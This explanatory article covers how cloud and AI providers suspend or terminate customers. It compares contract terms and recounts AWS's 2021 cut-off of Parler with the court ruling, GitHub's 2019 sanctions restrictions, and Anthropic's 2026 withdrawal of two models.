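# Cloud and AI providers cutting off customers: Parler, sanctioned firms and rival labs

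## How can a provider cut off a customer?

Cloud computing is the rental of computing power, storage and software over the internet. The customer uses machines in someone else's data centre and reaches them through an account. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud arm, rents out servers, storage and databases. Microsoft does the same and also rents out finished software such as email and office programs. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, stores programmers' source code. AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to hosted models in a similar way. These models run on the developer's machines or a cloud partner's, and the customer sends them requests and receives answers.

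Cloud and AI providers control the machines that run their services, so they can stop serving a customer, sometimes within hours. A cut-off is any such withdrawal of a hosted service, whether temporary or permanent. AWS stopped hosting the social network Parler in January 2021, Microsoft suspended services to the Indian oil refiner Nayara Energy in 2025, and in June 2026 a US government order led Anthropic to take two models offline for everyone.

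### What the customer rents

Customers own their data but rent nearly everything they need to make use of it. Under its customer agreement, last revised in June, AWS (2026) gets no rights to what customers store beyond the permission it needs to run the service. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, customers also own what the model writes for them. But the May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement gave customers "only a limited right to use" the service itself.

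The provider controls the account, the keys, the machines and the updates. The account links a customer's identity, payments and permissions, and everything else depends on it. A key is a string of characters that the customer's software sends with each request to the API, the interface through which programs reach a hosted service. If the provider has disabled the key, its machines reject the request. The provider can also stop the machines, and it decides which version of a program or model runs on them.

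Because the provider controls which versions of a hosted program are available, customers can lose one they rely on even when nobody has done anything wrong. The program stops working on the day the provider removes it, while software on a customer's own computer usually keeps working after its maker stops supporting it. On 31 July 2026, GitHub (2026) made a routine announcement that it would retire six models from Copilot, its programming assistant, on 1 September, and suggested a replacement for each. AWS commits to 12 months' notice before it discontinues a material function that a customer is using, unless an emergency, an intellectual property dispute or the law requires it to act sooner.

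### How access ends

AWS may suspend a customer's access to one or all of its services "immediately upon notice" if it reasonably determines that the customer's use creates a security risk, could expose AWS or others to liability or could be fraudulent, or that the customer has materially breached the agreement, failed to pay or become insolvent. The customer then has 30 days to get the account reinstated, according to a help article that AWS updated in March 2026. If the account was suspended over an unpaid bill and the customer pays by credit card, services return within a few minutes. If it was suspended for another reason, AWS may ask for more information by email before it reviews the case. While the account is suspended, neither the customer nor AWS's support staff can delete anything in it.

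If an account is not reinstated within 30 days, AWS closes it. After a further period, AWS makes the closure permanent and deletes the content. The help article lists that further period as 60 days, but AWS's guide for customers who close their own accounts lists it as 90.

Microsoft's *Azure subscription states* describes what happens when Microsoft disables a subscription to Azure, its cloud. The customer's virtual machines (simulated computers that share real hardware) shut down and release their share of that hardware. Storage becomes read-only. The customer can still retrieve or delete files but cannot create or change them, and Microsoft deletes everything after between 1 and 90 days, depending on the type of subscription.

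A provider can disable a key without closing the account. Software that relies on the key then gets an error instead of an answer. OpenAI's guide to error codes lists code 401 for a key that has been revoked, deleted or deactivated, but a mistyped key produces the same code. An engineer therefore cannot tell from the code alone whether the company has lost its access or someone entered the key incorrectly, and has to look for an email from the provider.

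A provider can block requests by region, based on where they appear to come from. OpenAI returns a 403 error to requests from countries it does not support. OpenAI's *Why can't I sign up due to "unsupported country"?* explains that people in those countries are also blocked when they try to open an account or create an API key. A regional block can stop a legitimate customer who is travelling, and it can miss someone who routes traffic through a server abroad.

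The broadest step is to withdraw a model from everyone. Accounts and keys still work, but requests for that model fail. Anthropic did this in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, then its newest models. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that its other models would stay available. The US government's order barred only foreign nationals. But a provider can target only groups it can identify, and Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

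### Suspension, termination and the customer's data

A provider can suspend a customer, which blocks access but leaves the contract and usually the stored data in place, or it can terminate the contract. The two differ most clearly in how much warning each provider must give.

| | AWS | Anthropic | OpenAI (May 2025 version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension | At once, on notice | Reasonable efforts to give written notice | Reasonable efforts to give notice first, but none where necessary |
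| Termination for breach | 30 days to put it right; at once if the customer cannot | 30 days to put it right | 30 days to put it right |
| Termination for no stated reason | 30 days' notice | 30 days' notice | Not among the grounds in the termination clause |
| Termination on legal grounds | At once, on notice | At once, on notice | Not among the grounds in the termination clause |

A provider that wants to act quickly will therefore usually suspend the service rather than terminate the contract. Thirty days' notice of termination does little to protect a customer if the provider can suspend service on the first day, and a business that depends on the service may fail before the contract ends. AWS can keep charging during a suspension, though it may choose not to, and Anthropic accepts no liability for a customer's losses from one.

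A customer that is cut off often loses its data later than its service. When AWS ends a contract for no stated reason, it does not delete the customer's content for 30 days and lets the customer retrieve it if the customer has paid what it owes. This grace period does not apply when AWS terminates for cause, because it has lost a technology partner, or to comply with the law or a government's request, so the customers who get the least warning have no contractual right to it. AWS makes customers responsible for their own backups, which are best made before any dispute begins. In its May 2025 agreement, OpenAI committed to deleting a customer's content within 30 days of termination unless the law required it to keep the material or the customer had agreed otherwise.

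A customer using a hosted model can keep copies of its prompts and the model's answers, much as it can copy a database, but it cannot copy the model. If the provider cuts it off, it has to find another model and adapt its software, and the new model may behave differently.

### Resellers and applications

Many customers never deal directly with the company that made the model they use. When Fable 5 came out in June 2026, AWS offered it through Amazon Bedrock, its own service for running AI models, and through Claude Platform on AWS. Anthropic operates that platform, while AWS handles billing and log-in (AWS, 2026). Google and Microsoft also offered the model on their clouds, and GitHub added it to Copilot.

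These routes can involve different accounts with different companies. A firm that loses its direct account with Anthropic may still be able to reach the same model through Bedrock, where AWS runs the service, or through an application whose maker holds the contract. A model can also remain available through a cloud partner after Anthropic retires it. Anthropic's *Claude on Amazon Bedrock (Opus 4.6 and earlier)* notes that cloud partners set their own retirement dates, which can differ from Anthropic's.

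The model maker's rules often still apply when another company sells access to the model, though. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes automated checks that may look for breaches of the model maker's terms as well as Amazon's. An undated copy of Anthropic's terms for Bedrock customers limits use to the countries Anthropic supports. GitHub's business customers who wanted Fable 5 had to let Anthropic keep their prompts and the model's outputs for up to 30 days so that it could run its automated systems for detecting harmful use. It is less clear how well these measures catch a determined customer who returns through a reseller, since the reseller may know who the customer is while the maker knows why it was cut off.

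A model's maker can also ask its partners to withdraw it. On 12 June 2026, AWS announced that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to both models "for all users in all regions" (Reuters, *AWS- Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5*). GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot the same day. A company that had bought Fable 5 from three suppliers as a precaution would have lost it from all three. Access could also return at different times. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gave 1 July as the date for restoring access on Anthropic's own services but set no date for the three clouds.

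Resellers can also suspend customers. Microsoft's *Subscription lifecycle states* explains how a partner that sells Microsoft subscriptions can do this, for instance over an unpaid bill. Ordinary users lose access to their files and services, but the customer's administrators can still reach the data, and Microsoft keeps billing the partner. If the suspension lasts to the end of the term, the subscription goes through disabled stages of 30 and then 90 days before deletion.

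A customer can also lose access because of a dispute it had no part in. Anthropic may suspend its customers if one of its vendors cuts Anthropic off, and AWS may terminate immediately if AWS loses a partner whose technology it needs for the service.

### The grounds for a cut-off

The most familiar ground for cutting off a customer is breach of terms, which AWS cited when it dropped Parler. Most providers' terms include an acceptable use policy, which lists what customers may not do with the service. The provider writes the policy, investigates complaints and makes the first decision on whether a customer has broken it. AWS's agreement requires reasonable grounds for suspension, but AWS is the first to judge whether its grounds are reasonable.

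Sanctions and other general laws are a second ground for cutting off a customer. Sanctions forbid dealings with named persons, companies or territories. Export controls restrict who may receive a technology, and can apply to foreign nationals inside the country. Such laws do not usually list the accounts they cover, so the provider has to work out which of its customers are affected. GitHub had to do this for users in sanctioned regions from 2019, and Microsoft had to do it for Nayara Energy after the European Union sanctioned the refiner.

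A specific government order leaves a provider much less to work out, because officials tell it which service to withdraw or whom to stop serving. Anthropic received such a directive in June 2026. Contracts can also allow cutoffs that the law doesn't require. AWS reserves the right to terminate immediately to comply with "requests of governmental entities", and a request need not have the force of an order.

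Finally, a provider may cut off a customer for commercial reasons. AWS and Anthropic can end a contract on 30 days' notice without giving a reason, and Anthropic may suspend a customer if serving it would materially raise the cost of the service. Anthropic and OpenAI (in its 2025 agreement) also place restrictions on using their services to develop competing AI models. Such rivalry led to several cut-offs by AI labs in 2025 and 2026.

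A single cutoff can rest on several of these grounds. When a lab enforces its ban on competing use, it is responding to a breach of its terms, but it wrote that term to protect its business. A provider may leave some countries off its supported list because of sanctions law and others because of company policy. When a provider has more than one ground available, it has an incentive to cite the one that looks best in public or is safest in court, so the ground it states is evidence of its motive but not proof.

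### Where the power stops

These methods all depend on the provider running the service. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, and run it on suitable hardware without the developer's further cooperation. The developer can stop publishing the model, withhold later versions or sue over a breach of the licence, but it cannot take back or disable a copy that a customer has already downloaded. If the customer runs that copy on rented machines, the cloud provider can still suspend the account.

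### What to ask of each case

Cut-offs are easier to compare when the same questions are asked about each. Did the provider, the maker of the model, a reseller or a government make the decision? What was the ground for it, and do the facts support it? How much notice did the customer have, and was it enough to copy data or move elsewhere? Could the customer appeal, and to anyone other than the company that had cut it off? How did the cut-off harm the customer and the people who relied on it? Did the provider restore the service, did the customer find another supplier, or did the activity stop?

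## Why did Amazon Web Services drop Parler, and why did a court refuse to restore it?

Parler is a social network that presented itself as a conservative alternative to Twitter. Amazon Web Services (AWS) suspended it just after midnight on 11 January 2021, five days after the riot at the US Capitol, because AWS concluded that Parler could not remove posts calling for violence fast enough. Parler sued that morning and asked a federal court in Seattle to make AWS restore the service. The judge refused ten days later, mainly because Parler had not denied breaking its contract, which let AWS suspend service immediately after a breach.

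Most of the detail comes from court filings by the two companies, both of which had a lot at stake. The judge ruled before either had to hand over internal documents, so several of their factual disputes remain unsettled.

### The agreement and the warnings

Parler signed up with AWS on 12 June 2018 by accepting its standard customer agreement. Parler had to ensure that its users' posts followed AWS's acceptable use policy, which banned "illegal, harmful, or offensive" use. If Parler learned of a violation, it had to suspend access immediately.

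Parler moderated lightly. It acted after someone reported a post, used a jury system to decide what to remove, and told users it wanted to keep removals to "the absolute minimum". On 17 November 2020, after receiving complaints, AWS sent Parler two examples of violent posts and asked whether they broke Parler's own rules. Parler replied two days later that it had referred one of them to its "regular contact for investigation". Over the next seven weeks, AWS reported more than 100 other posts, according to its *Opposition to Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2021). In these posts, users called for people to form militias, assassinate liberal leaders on 20 January (the day of Joe Biden's inauguration) and shoot police officers.

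In its reply to AWS's brief, Parler (2021) described a friendlier relationship. It told the court that it had investigated and removed what AWS flagged, that AWS had flagged no specific posts between 19 December and 8 January, and that AWS had never called its moderation system inadequate. AWS had also been trying to sell Parler more services. In November and December the two companies discussed moving Parler onto Amazon's proprietary databases, which would have made it harder for Parler to leave. In December an AWS account manager wrote that he was "definitely in this journey with you" on abuse reports.

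AWS accepted that Parler took posts down, but complained that it was slow and sometimes needed several reminders. The companies also disagreed about when the reports arrived. AWS told Parler on 9 January that it had reported 98 posts over several weeks. Parler later said it had received reports of 108 posts on 8 and 9 January alone. If Parler's count is right, AWS sent most of its reports after the riot, and far fewer between November and the riot than it described.

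### The weekend of the cut-off

On 6 January 2021, supporters of President Donald Trump who wanted to overturn the election result stormed the Capitol. Twitter banned Trump two days later. Many of his supporters left for Parler, whose US installations rose 355% that day. The surge knocked Parler offline for seven hours and left it with a backlog of 26,000 reports of posts that Parler said "potentially encouraged violence". Parler's chief executive, John Matze, told AWS about the backlog on a call. Parler said it had cut the backlog to about 1,000 by the end of Sunday 10 January.

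AWS spoke to Parler's executives on 8 and 9 January but was not convinced by their plan for moderating posts. AWS said Parler proposed to rely almost entirely on volunteers. Parler said it was also testing software to screen posts before they appeared, and had offered to use Amazon's.

Google and Apple removed Parler from their app stores that same weekend. (AWS dated both removals to 9 January, but Parler dated Google's to the 8th.) This made it harder for Parler to sign up new users, but people who already had the app could still use it. Losing AWS shut everyone out of both the app and the website.

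On the evening of Saturday 9 January, AWS emailed Parler to say it would suspend the account at 11:59 p.m. Pacific time the next day. It said that violent posts were increasing and that Parler had no effective way to deal with them, which created "a very real risk to public safety". It promised to preserve Parler's data and help move it elsewhere. Parler at first accused AWS of leaking the email to the news site BuzzFeed more than an hour before sending it. AWS replied that Parler had misread a Central time stamp as Pacific, and in later court papers Parler put the email's arrival two hours earlier, at 5:19 p.m. On that timing, Parler had a little under 31 hours' notice.

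### The 30-day clause

Parler's *Verified Complaint* (2021) based its claim for breach of contract on section 7.2(b)(i) of the customer agreement, which let either side end the contract for a material breach that the other had not fixed within 30 days of notice. Parler said that it had removed everything AWS flagged, and that in any case AWS had given it only hours of notice instead of the required 30 days.

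AWS answered that it had suspended the account without terminating the contract, so the 30-day period did not apply. Section 6 of the contract let it suspend a customer immediately for a breach.

Parler argued that the suspension was really a termination. The agreement provided only for temporary suspension, and Parler said AWS officials had told it in their last call that there was nothing it could do to get the service back. Parler also pointed to AWS's offer to help move its data, which made little sense if AWS expected it to return. Parler seems to have had the stronger argument about what AWS was doing.

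But whether AWS had suspended or terminated Parler made no difference to the result. In the *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021), Judge Barbara Rothstein of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington pointed to the next provision, section 7.2(b)(ii). It let AWS terminate immediately, with no chance to fix the problem, whenever it had the right to suspend under section 6. A breach gave AWS that right, so AWS could do either at once if Parler was in breach. Parler had not denied that posts on its site violated the policy. It had argued only about notice, and its lawyers had not addressed section 7.2(b)(ii).

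In March, Parler brought a new case in a Washington state court. In its *Complaint* (2021), the company denied that it had breached the contract. It argued that no social network can stop every bad post from appearing, and that AWS had known from the start that Parler removed posts only afterwards. Parler said its promise to "ensure" that users followed the policy therefore could not mean that a single violent post was a breach. It also argued that the judge's reading made the 30-day clause pointless, since AWS would never need to wait 30 days if any breach let it terminate at once. Washington's courts try to avoid readings that leave a clause with no effect, and they generally read ambiguous wording against the company that drafted it.

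The argument that the clause would be pointless is weaker than it first looks. The 30 days applied to "either party", so on AWS's reading a customer wanting to leave over a breach by AWS would still have to wait. That may be enough to give the clause a purpose, though the waiting period would then protect AWS and hardly ever the customer. Parler's point about past dealings seems stronger. For two and a half years, AWS had hosted a network that it knew moderated content after the fact, and it had tried to sell Parler more services.

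Lawyers who followed the case disagreed about whether the result was fair, but agreed on who would win. In *Court Rejects Parler's Demand That Amazon Host Its Services*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, the lawyer Venkat Balasubramani wrote that the contract ruling "felt unfair" because a notice period should ordinarily bind both sides, but he thought AWS plainly had the right to suspend Parler. Customers now have slightly more grounds to contest a suspension, because the current contract requires a material breach, while the version Rothstein quoted let AWS suspend a customer that was "in breach".

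### The alleged deal with Twitter

Parler also accused AWS of conspiring with Twitter. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, bans agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade, so to win, Parler had to show an agreement.

Parler had only circumstantial evidence. On 15 December 2020, AWS had announced a multi-year deal to deliver Twitter's feed. Less than a month later, about a day after Twitter banned Trump and Twitter users began leaving for Parler, AWS announced it would cut Parler off. Parler also pointed to unequal treatment. AWS's letter cited a Parler post about hanging people that carried a hashtag abusing Vice President Mike Pence. But "Hang Mike Pence" had trended on Twitter on 8 January, with more than 14,000 tweets, and AWS had not threatened to suspend Twitter.

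AWS replied that it could not have suspended Twitter's feed because it did not host the feed. The companies had signed the December deal, but the work had not begun. An AWS executive also swore to knowing of no discussions between AWS and Twitter about Parler. Rothstein called Parler's evidence "dwindlingly slight" and found nothing to suggest that the companies had acted together.

AWS's answer is correct but narrower than it sounds. AWS had been providing Twitter with storage, computing and delivery of images and videos for more than a decade, according to the companies' announcement, which Parler quoted in its complaint, so it had services it could have withdrawn. But treating two customers differently does not amount to conspiring with one of them, and Balasubramani doubted that Twitter was a large enough customer to sway AWS.

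Techdirt's *Judge Easily Rejects Parler's Demands To Have Amazon Reinstate Parler* pointed out a further problem with the competition claim. Matze had told the court that Parler had approached at least six other very large hosting providers. The existence of so many suggests a competitive market, even though all of them refused to host Parler.

### The question of motive

Parler's third claim was that AWS had wrongly interfered with its relationships with the 15 million users it said it had. Under Washington law, Parler had to show that AWS had an improper purpose or used improper means. It alleged that AWS had acted out of political hostility and to protect Twitter.

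On the day AWS sent its letter, some Amazon employees publicly demanded that the company drop Parler. In the later state case, Parler added that Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, had called on Amazon the day before the letter to deny Parler service until 21 January unless it agreed to remove all posts inciting violence around the inauguration. Parler also produced messages in which an AWS representative repeatedly asked Matze whether Trump would join.

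Rothstein had seen only part of this when she ruled. She found no more than "the scantest speculation" of an improper motive, and noted that a company that uses its legal rights in good faith is not interfering improperly. The additional material shows that AWS was under political pressure and knew Trump might move to Parler, but not that AWS would have kept a left-wing network with the same backlog. The representative may also have asked the questions out of ordinary commercial interest, since Parler was negotiating for more server capacity at the time.

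Balasubramani thought Parler was unlikely to win, but also doubted that AWS could show it treated all its customers alike, and thought current events and public relations had prompted its decision. That is probably the best reading of the evidence. The violations were real, but there had also been violations in November, and AWS acted on them only after the riot.

### Harm and the public interest

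Parler asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that applies until a case is decided. To get one, a company must show that it is likely to win and likely to suffer harm that money could not later repair, that the balance of hardship favours it, and that the order would serve the public interest. Courts in the western United States sometimes accept "serious questions" in place of a likely win, but only if the hardships tip sharply towards the company asking.

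Matze's public statements had made it harder for Parler's lawyers to argue harm. On the evening of AWS's letter, he told users that Parler should be running again after less than 12 hours of downtime because it had never relied on Amazon's proprietary infrastructure, and that many companies were competing for its business. In the complaint he verified the next day, Parler said that its app and website were both written to work with AWS's technology, that moving would mean rewriting code, and that it had no other options. AWS quoted his posts in response. Parler warned that it faced "extinction" and explained that it had expected to find a new host quickly, but the publicity had driven hosts away.

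Parler also conceded that money could compensate for much of the damage. Rothstein accepted that the harm "may be irreparable" but did not decide whether it was likely to be.

Rothstein thought that the financial hardship might well fall most heavily on Parler. But she also weighed AWS's interest in preventing customers from using its machines to promote violence, and concluded that the balance did not tip sharply in Parler's favour. On the public interest, Parler had argued that it was already building a better moderation system. Rothstein replied that the system was not ready, so restoring the service would bring back the same kind of posts. The riot had happened only two weeks earlier, and she rejected any suggestion that the public interest required AWS to host such posts.

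The judge did not decide how large a part Parler had played in the riot. AWS said that people had used it to "incite, organize, and coordinate" the attack. Parler answered that no one whose arrest the press had reported before the lawsuit had a Parler account. It later cited a Forbes count of the charging papers for 223 people, 73 of which mentioned Facebook. Facebook had far more users than Parler, though, so the count is weak evidence of which network was more dangerous for its size.

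Rothstein did not dismiss any of Parler's three claims. She ruled only that they were too weak to justify restoring the service while the case continued. She did not rule on free speech, because Parler had not claimed a violation of the First Amendment, which restricts governments and not private companies. She also did not mention AWS's defence under Section 230, a US law that protects online services which remove objectionable material in good faith. The order therefore left unresolved Parler's argument that the law could not cover the removal of an entire site, including millions of accounts that had broken no rules.

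### Should a hosting company judge speech?

In comments added to Balasubramani's post, law professor Eric Goldman sided firmly with AWS. He argued that once AWS knew what was on Parler, it ran legal and commercial risks by continuing to host it. Some users may have been conspiring to commit federal crimes, and Section 230 gives no protection against federal criminal charges. AWS's own internet suppliers might also have required it to impose similar rules on its customers. Goldman thought AWS's demand that Parler clean up the site was reasonable, but that Parler could not meet it because it had no proper moderation.

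Goldman also blamed Parler for depending on one supplier for an essential service. Having a backup supplier is good advice for most businesses, but it might not have kept Parler online. Six other large providers turned Parler down when it asked, and a second host under contract could have dropped it the same weekend.

Civil liberties groups worry about internet infrastructure companies such as AWS deciding what people may say. A social network can delete one post or ban one user, but a host usually can't be that precise. When AWS suspended Parler, it silenced users who had done nothing wrong along with those who had threatened to kill people. If the other large hosts also refuse the customer, it has few alternatives, and it has no constitutional claim against them because they are private companies.

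Providers can also cut off customers who have little in common with Parler. In April 2018 Cloudflare, which speeds up websites and shields them from attack, stopped serving Switter, a social network for sex workers, after Congress passed two bills aimed at online sex trafficking. A company worried about its liability may well find it easier to drop a small and unpopular customer than to work out which of its users are breaking the law.

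Balasubramani noted that a court order forcing Amazon to carry Parler's content might itself create a First Amendment problem. A longer notice period would be a milder remedy and would answer the complaint that Parler had no time to move. But 30 days' notice from 9 January would have kept Parler online well past the inauguration, where AWS told the court it feared violence. A provider that believes an attack is days away can hardly give a month's notice, so whether shorter notice is justified depends largely on whether the provider is right about the danger. Nobody outside AWS reviewed its judgement before it cut Parler off.

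### Parler's return and the later lawsuits

Parler was offline for more than a month, though Matze had forecast less than 12 hours. On the day of Rothstein's ruling, it had only a bare-bones web page, run with help from a Russian-owned service, Rosenblatt (2021) reported in *Parler loses early legal battle to get its Trump-friendly social network back*. The service was DDoS-Guard, a web security company. Neither the app nor the social network was working yet, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Dead end for Parler*. Matze now said that restoring them would be difficult because the site had depended so heavily on Amazon's engineering. He also said that Amazon's action had deterred other suppliers.

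The website and app came back in mid-February, hosted by SkySilk, a cloud company in Los Angeles, MyNorthwest reported. SkySilk said it did not condone hate but did not want to act as judge and jury over its customers. Matze, who had lost his job as chief executive, sued Parler in March, claiming that its investors had conspired to push him out and take his 40% stake, according to Fortune's *Conservative social media site Parler sued by cofounder* (2021).

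Parler dropped its federal case on 2 March 2021 but kept the right to sue again, and it filed the state case the same day. It now sought damages instead of asking AWS to host it. GeekWire reported that the new 66-page complaint contained 15 counts, including defamation and negligence. Parler said that it had been worth a billion dollars before the cut-off and had since lost tens of millions of current and future users and hundreds of millions of dollars a year in advertising. It also newly alleged that, after the cut-off, AWS had left a directory service running that led hackers to Parler's backup servers, and had sold Parler users' data. AWS told Law&Crime that the claims had no merit and that it served customers "across the political spectrum".

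The companies then spent months arguing over which court should hear the case. Amazon had moved it to federal court by 3 March, according to Law Street Media. Rothstein eventually sent it back to state court. The Chronicle reported that she sealed the order to protect information about who owned Parler, although badly redacted filings had already revealed that the conservative donors Rebekah and Jennifer Mercer controlled the company.

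No judgment or settlement in the state case appears to be public. Parlement Technologies, which once owned Parler, later went bankrupt, and on 7 August 2025 a Delaware judge confirmed the plan to liquidate it, according to Law360's *Parlement Technologies, Inc*.

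## How did GitHub apply US sanctions to its users?

GitHub restricted users in Iran, Syria and Crimea in July 2019 because it believed US sanctions required it to, whereas AWS dropped Parler for breaking AWS's own rules. GitHub gave the users no warning, and some could not get their private code back. It has since restored full service in Iran, under a US government licence, and in Syria, but Crimea remains restricted.

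### What US sanctions forbid

The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the US Treasury, administers sanctions that bind American companies. Some apply to a territory and, according to GitHub's *Global software collaboration in the face of sanctions* (2019), generally forbid US companies to do business with a sanctioned country or anyone in it. A programmer in Tehran, for example, comes under the Iran sanctions because he lives there, and would no longer be subject to them if he moved out of Iran. Other sanctions apply to people and organisations anywhere in the world that the government has named on its list of Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons.

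OFAC can license activity that sanctions otherwise forbid. Anyone who meets the conditions of a general licence can rely on it without applying. A specific licence covers only the party that applied for it, and OFAC decides those applications case by case, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig noted about internet services in Crimea.

The general licence for Crimea, OFAC's *General License No. 9*, lets US companies provide services for personal communication over the internet, such as chat, email and blogging, if they are "widely available to the public at no cost to the user". The licence does not cover services meant for people on the blocked list, and OFAC expects companies to check for them. The law firm Baker McKenzie compared the licence to existing ones for Cuba, Iran, Sudan and Syria.

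Those conditions fit most of what GitHub did in 2019, when it kept free public projects open for personal communication and closed paid services. They don't explain as well why it also closed private projects on free accounts. GitHub conceded that OFAC's rules were designed for more traditional trade and that applying them to digital services "involves some uncertainty". Its restrictions therefore depended partly on how cautiously it chose to read the law.

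### The restrictions of July 2019

A GitHub repository holds a project's code and a record of every change. Anyone can read a public repository, while the owner of a private one chooses who can see it. On 25 July 2019, developers in Iran and elsewhere began receiving emails saying GitHub had restricted their accounts. GeekWire reported that they lost access to private repositories, paid organisation accounts and GitHub's marketplace for programming tools, but could still use public repositories. GitHub also listed Cuba and North Korea as restricted.

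At first, GitHub blocked more than that. Some users could not delete their own public repositories, and websites hosted on GitHub Pages went offline, according to IASGE's *U.S. Sanctions Impact on the Git Community*, written by librarians and researchers who study how to preserve scholarly code. A Tehran programmer known as Jadi lost access to four of his books this way, according to Al Jazeera's *Locked out*. GitHub reversed many of these restrictions after about three days.

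The owner of a restricted free account could regain access to a private repository only by making it public, which GitHub warns "cannot be undone". This was little use to a business that needed to keep its code private. One Iranian user publicly asked GitHub for the source code of their PhD projects and promised to delete the account afterwards. Developers often keep a copy of a repository on their own computer, and those who did lost much less.

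Hamed Saeedi, a developer in Iran, had used GitHub since 2012. He moved all his work there in January 2019, when GitHub began to offer unlimited private repositories for free. Six months later he lost access without notice or a chance to make a backup. IASGE reported that when he asked for his data, GitHub told him it could not legally send an export of disabled repositories. IASGE also found that by 30 July restricted users could at least delete their repositories. GitHub's current policy is stricter, and the company now tells some restricted users that the law does not allow them to download or delete private content.

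Nat Friedman, then GitHub's chief executive, said that GitHub's understanding of the law "does not give us the option to give anyone advance notice". IASGE asked which law he meant, since other companies had given notice. GitLab, a competitor, had warned users in six sanctioned places that they might lose access when it moved from Microsoft's cloud to Google's, and had advised them to download their code first. GitLab's warning shows that another company subject to the same sanctions thought it could tell people to save their work, though it does not prove Friedman wrong, because GitLab was planning a move and could choose its date.

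### Nationality, residence and internet address

Friedman said the restrictions depended on where people lived and were located, not on their nationality or heritage. Under that rule, an Iranian citizen living in Finland should keep a full account, but a Russian citizen living in Crimea should not. Anatoliy Kashkin, a 21-year-old developer in Crimea, warned that he might have to stop maintaining his program GameHub.

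US law does not generally require companies to turn away Iranians wherever they are. In 2012, after an Apple employee refused to sell a laptop to a customer overheard speaking Persian, the State Department said that no US law or policy stopped companies from selling products in the United States to Iranian citizens for use there, as EFF, a digital rights group, recalled. (The US order of June 2026 that took two Anthropic models offline did turn on nationality.)

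GitHub infers where users live from several sources, including internet addresses and payment history. An internet address shows roughly where someone is connecting from, not where they live, so an emigrant who logs in while visiting family in Tehran looks like a resident. A payment record may be years out of date.

GitHub did restrict some accounts by mistake. Farzad YZ, a software engineer who said he lived and worked in Finland, had to appeal after GitHub restricted his. Al Jazeera reported that other Iranians abroad had received the same emails, and the National Iranian American Council complained of "potential over-enforcement". Saeedi accused GitHub of selecting people by nationality. The reported cases do not establish that, because restricting accounts over old payments or trips home would also have affected Iranians more often than anyone else.

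GamesIndustry.biz's *US trade sanctions force GitHub to restrict access* reported that under the 2019 rules, anyone who travelled to a restricted region could lose access and had to leave and then file an appeal to get it back. In its current policy, GitHub says only that it may restore the account once the traveller is outside the region.

Friedman promised that people flagged by mistake could have the restrictions lifted "within hours", according to Game World Observer. IASGE expected Farzad YZ's appeal to take longer because GitHub had to check his identity documents. A later version of GitHub's *Individual Account Appeal Form* required users to list any stays in restricted regions over the previous 24 months and explain why they had used GitHub there. They also had to upload both sides of a government identity document and a photograph of themselves holding it. GitHub decided the appeals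 itself. An appeal could correct a mistake about where someone lived, but it could not help Kashkin, who lived in Crimea.

The messaging company Slack had made similar errors seven months earlier, in December 2018, when it deactivated accounts it linked to sanctioned countries, including those of Iranians who had left Iran. It apologised and said it would instead block connections from those countries, so that people could use their accounts again once they left. This approach is less disruptive for travellers and emigrants, but easier for residents to evade.

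Companies outside the sanctioned regions could be restricted because of their staff. GitHub restricts an organisation if its key people or members show "sufficient ties" to a restricted territory. Nizek, a software company based in Kuwait, was a regular paying customer, but its developers in Tehran suddenly could not reach their code. It moved to Bitbucket, a competing service, and also began keeping data on its own servers, at greater cost.

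### How many developers stopped?

*The Impact of Sanctions on GitHub Developers and Activities* (Fan, Hovhannisyan and colleagues, 2024) has the best available figures on Iran. It followed 5,743 developers who listed Iran as their location and had joined GitHub by the end of 2019. About 34% made no contributions while the restrictions were in force, and almost 96% of those came back after GitHub lifted the restrictions. Another 3,748 contributed throughout.

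The return rate is probably too high because Fan and colleagues had already removed users with no contributions in 2022, which would exclude most people who had left for good. They also describe users who kept contributing as having found a way around the sanctions, but many may not have needed one because public repositories had stayed open. Some developers also stop contributing for a year or more for reasons unrelated to sanctions. The study still suggests that the restrictions did not drive most active Iranian developers off GitHub, but it cannot show how much private or commercial work they lost.

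### The Iran licence

On 5 January 2021, GitHub's *Advancing developer freedom* (2021) announced that OFAC, the US sanctions office, had licensed the company to offer Iranian developers all its services, "private and public, free and paid". This was a specific licence, issued only to GitHub, so it did not cover competitors.

Friedman wrote that GitHub had made its case to the Treasury over two years, according to Telangana Today's *GitHub to operate in Iran after green signal from US* (2021). If so, GitHub began doing this about six months before it locked anyone out, around the time Saeedi was moving his private work onto the site.

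GitHub argued that giving developers access served US foreign policy. In 2019 it said that sharing code supported the government's commitment to the free flow of information, and its policy still argues that private repositories advance "human progress" and international communication. Statements by American officials gave this argument some support. The day before GitHub's restrictions began, Brian Hook, the US special representative for Iran, told Iranians that they deserved access to information and denied that sanctions blocked communications technology.

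Security was another argument for the licence. Sanctions had left Iranians relying largely on domestic tools that the state could monitor, which was especially dangerous for dissidents, according to the Center for Human Rights in Iran's *U.S. Government, Companies Can Do More to Promote Internet Freedom in Iran* (2021).

The licence allowed GitHub to sell subscriptions in Iran, but the companies that process its payments might still refuse money from there. The licence covers only cloud services. GitHub's policy still prohibits exporting Enterprise Server, the version that customers run on their own machines, to Iran, and requires separate authorisation for Copilot.

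### Who is still restricted in 2026?

After the Iran announcement, GitHub said it would seek similar licences for Syria and Crimea. For Syria, OFAC issued a broad general licence on 23 May 2025 and removed its sanctions regulations on 26 August. On 5 September, GitHub said it was restoring private and paid features in Syria and would also offer Copilot there. It credited looser export controls as well as the end of sanctions, which may be why it had not acted in May.

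Each provider has to change its own systems when sanctions end. In late August, Ballour (2025) was still asking Fedora, which makes a free operating system, to let people in Syria reach its websites without disguising their location.

The table compares GitHub's restrictions in July 2019 with its policy as it stood in July 2026.

| Place | July 2019 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | Private and paid services blocked | Open under the OFAC licence |
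| Syria | Private and paid services blocked | Open |
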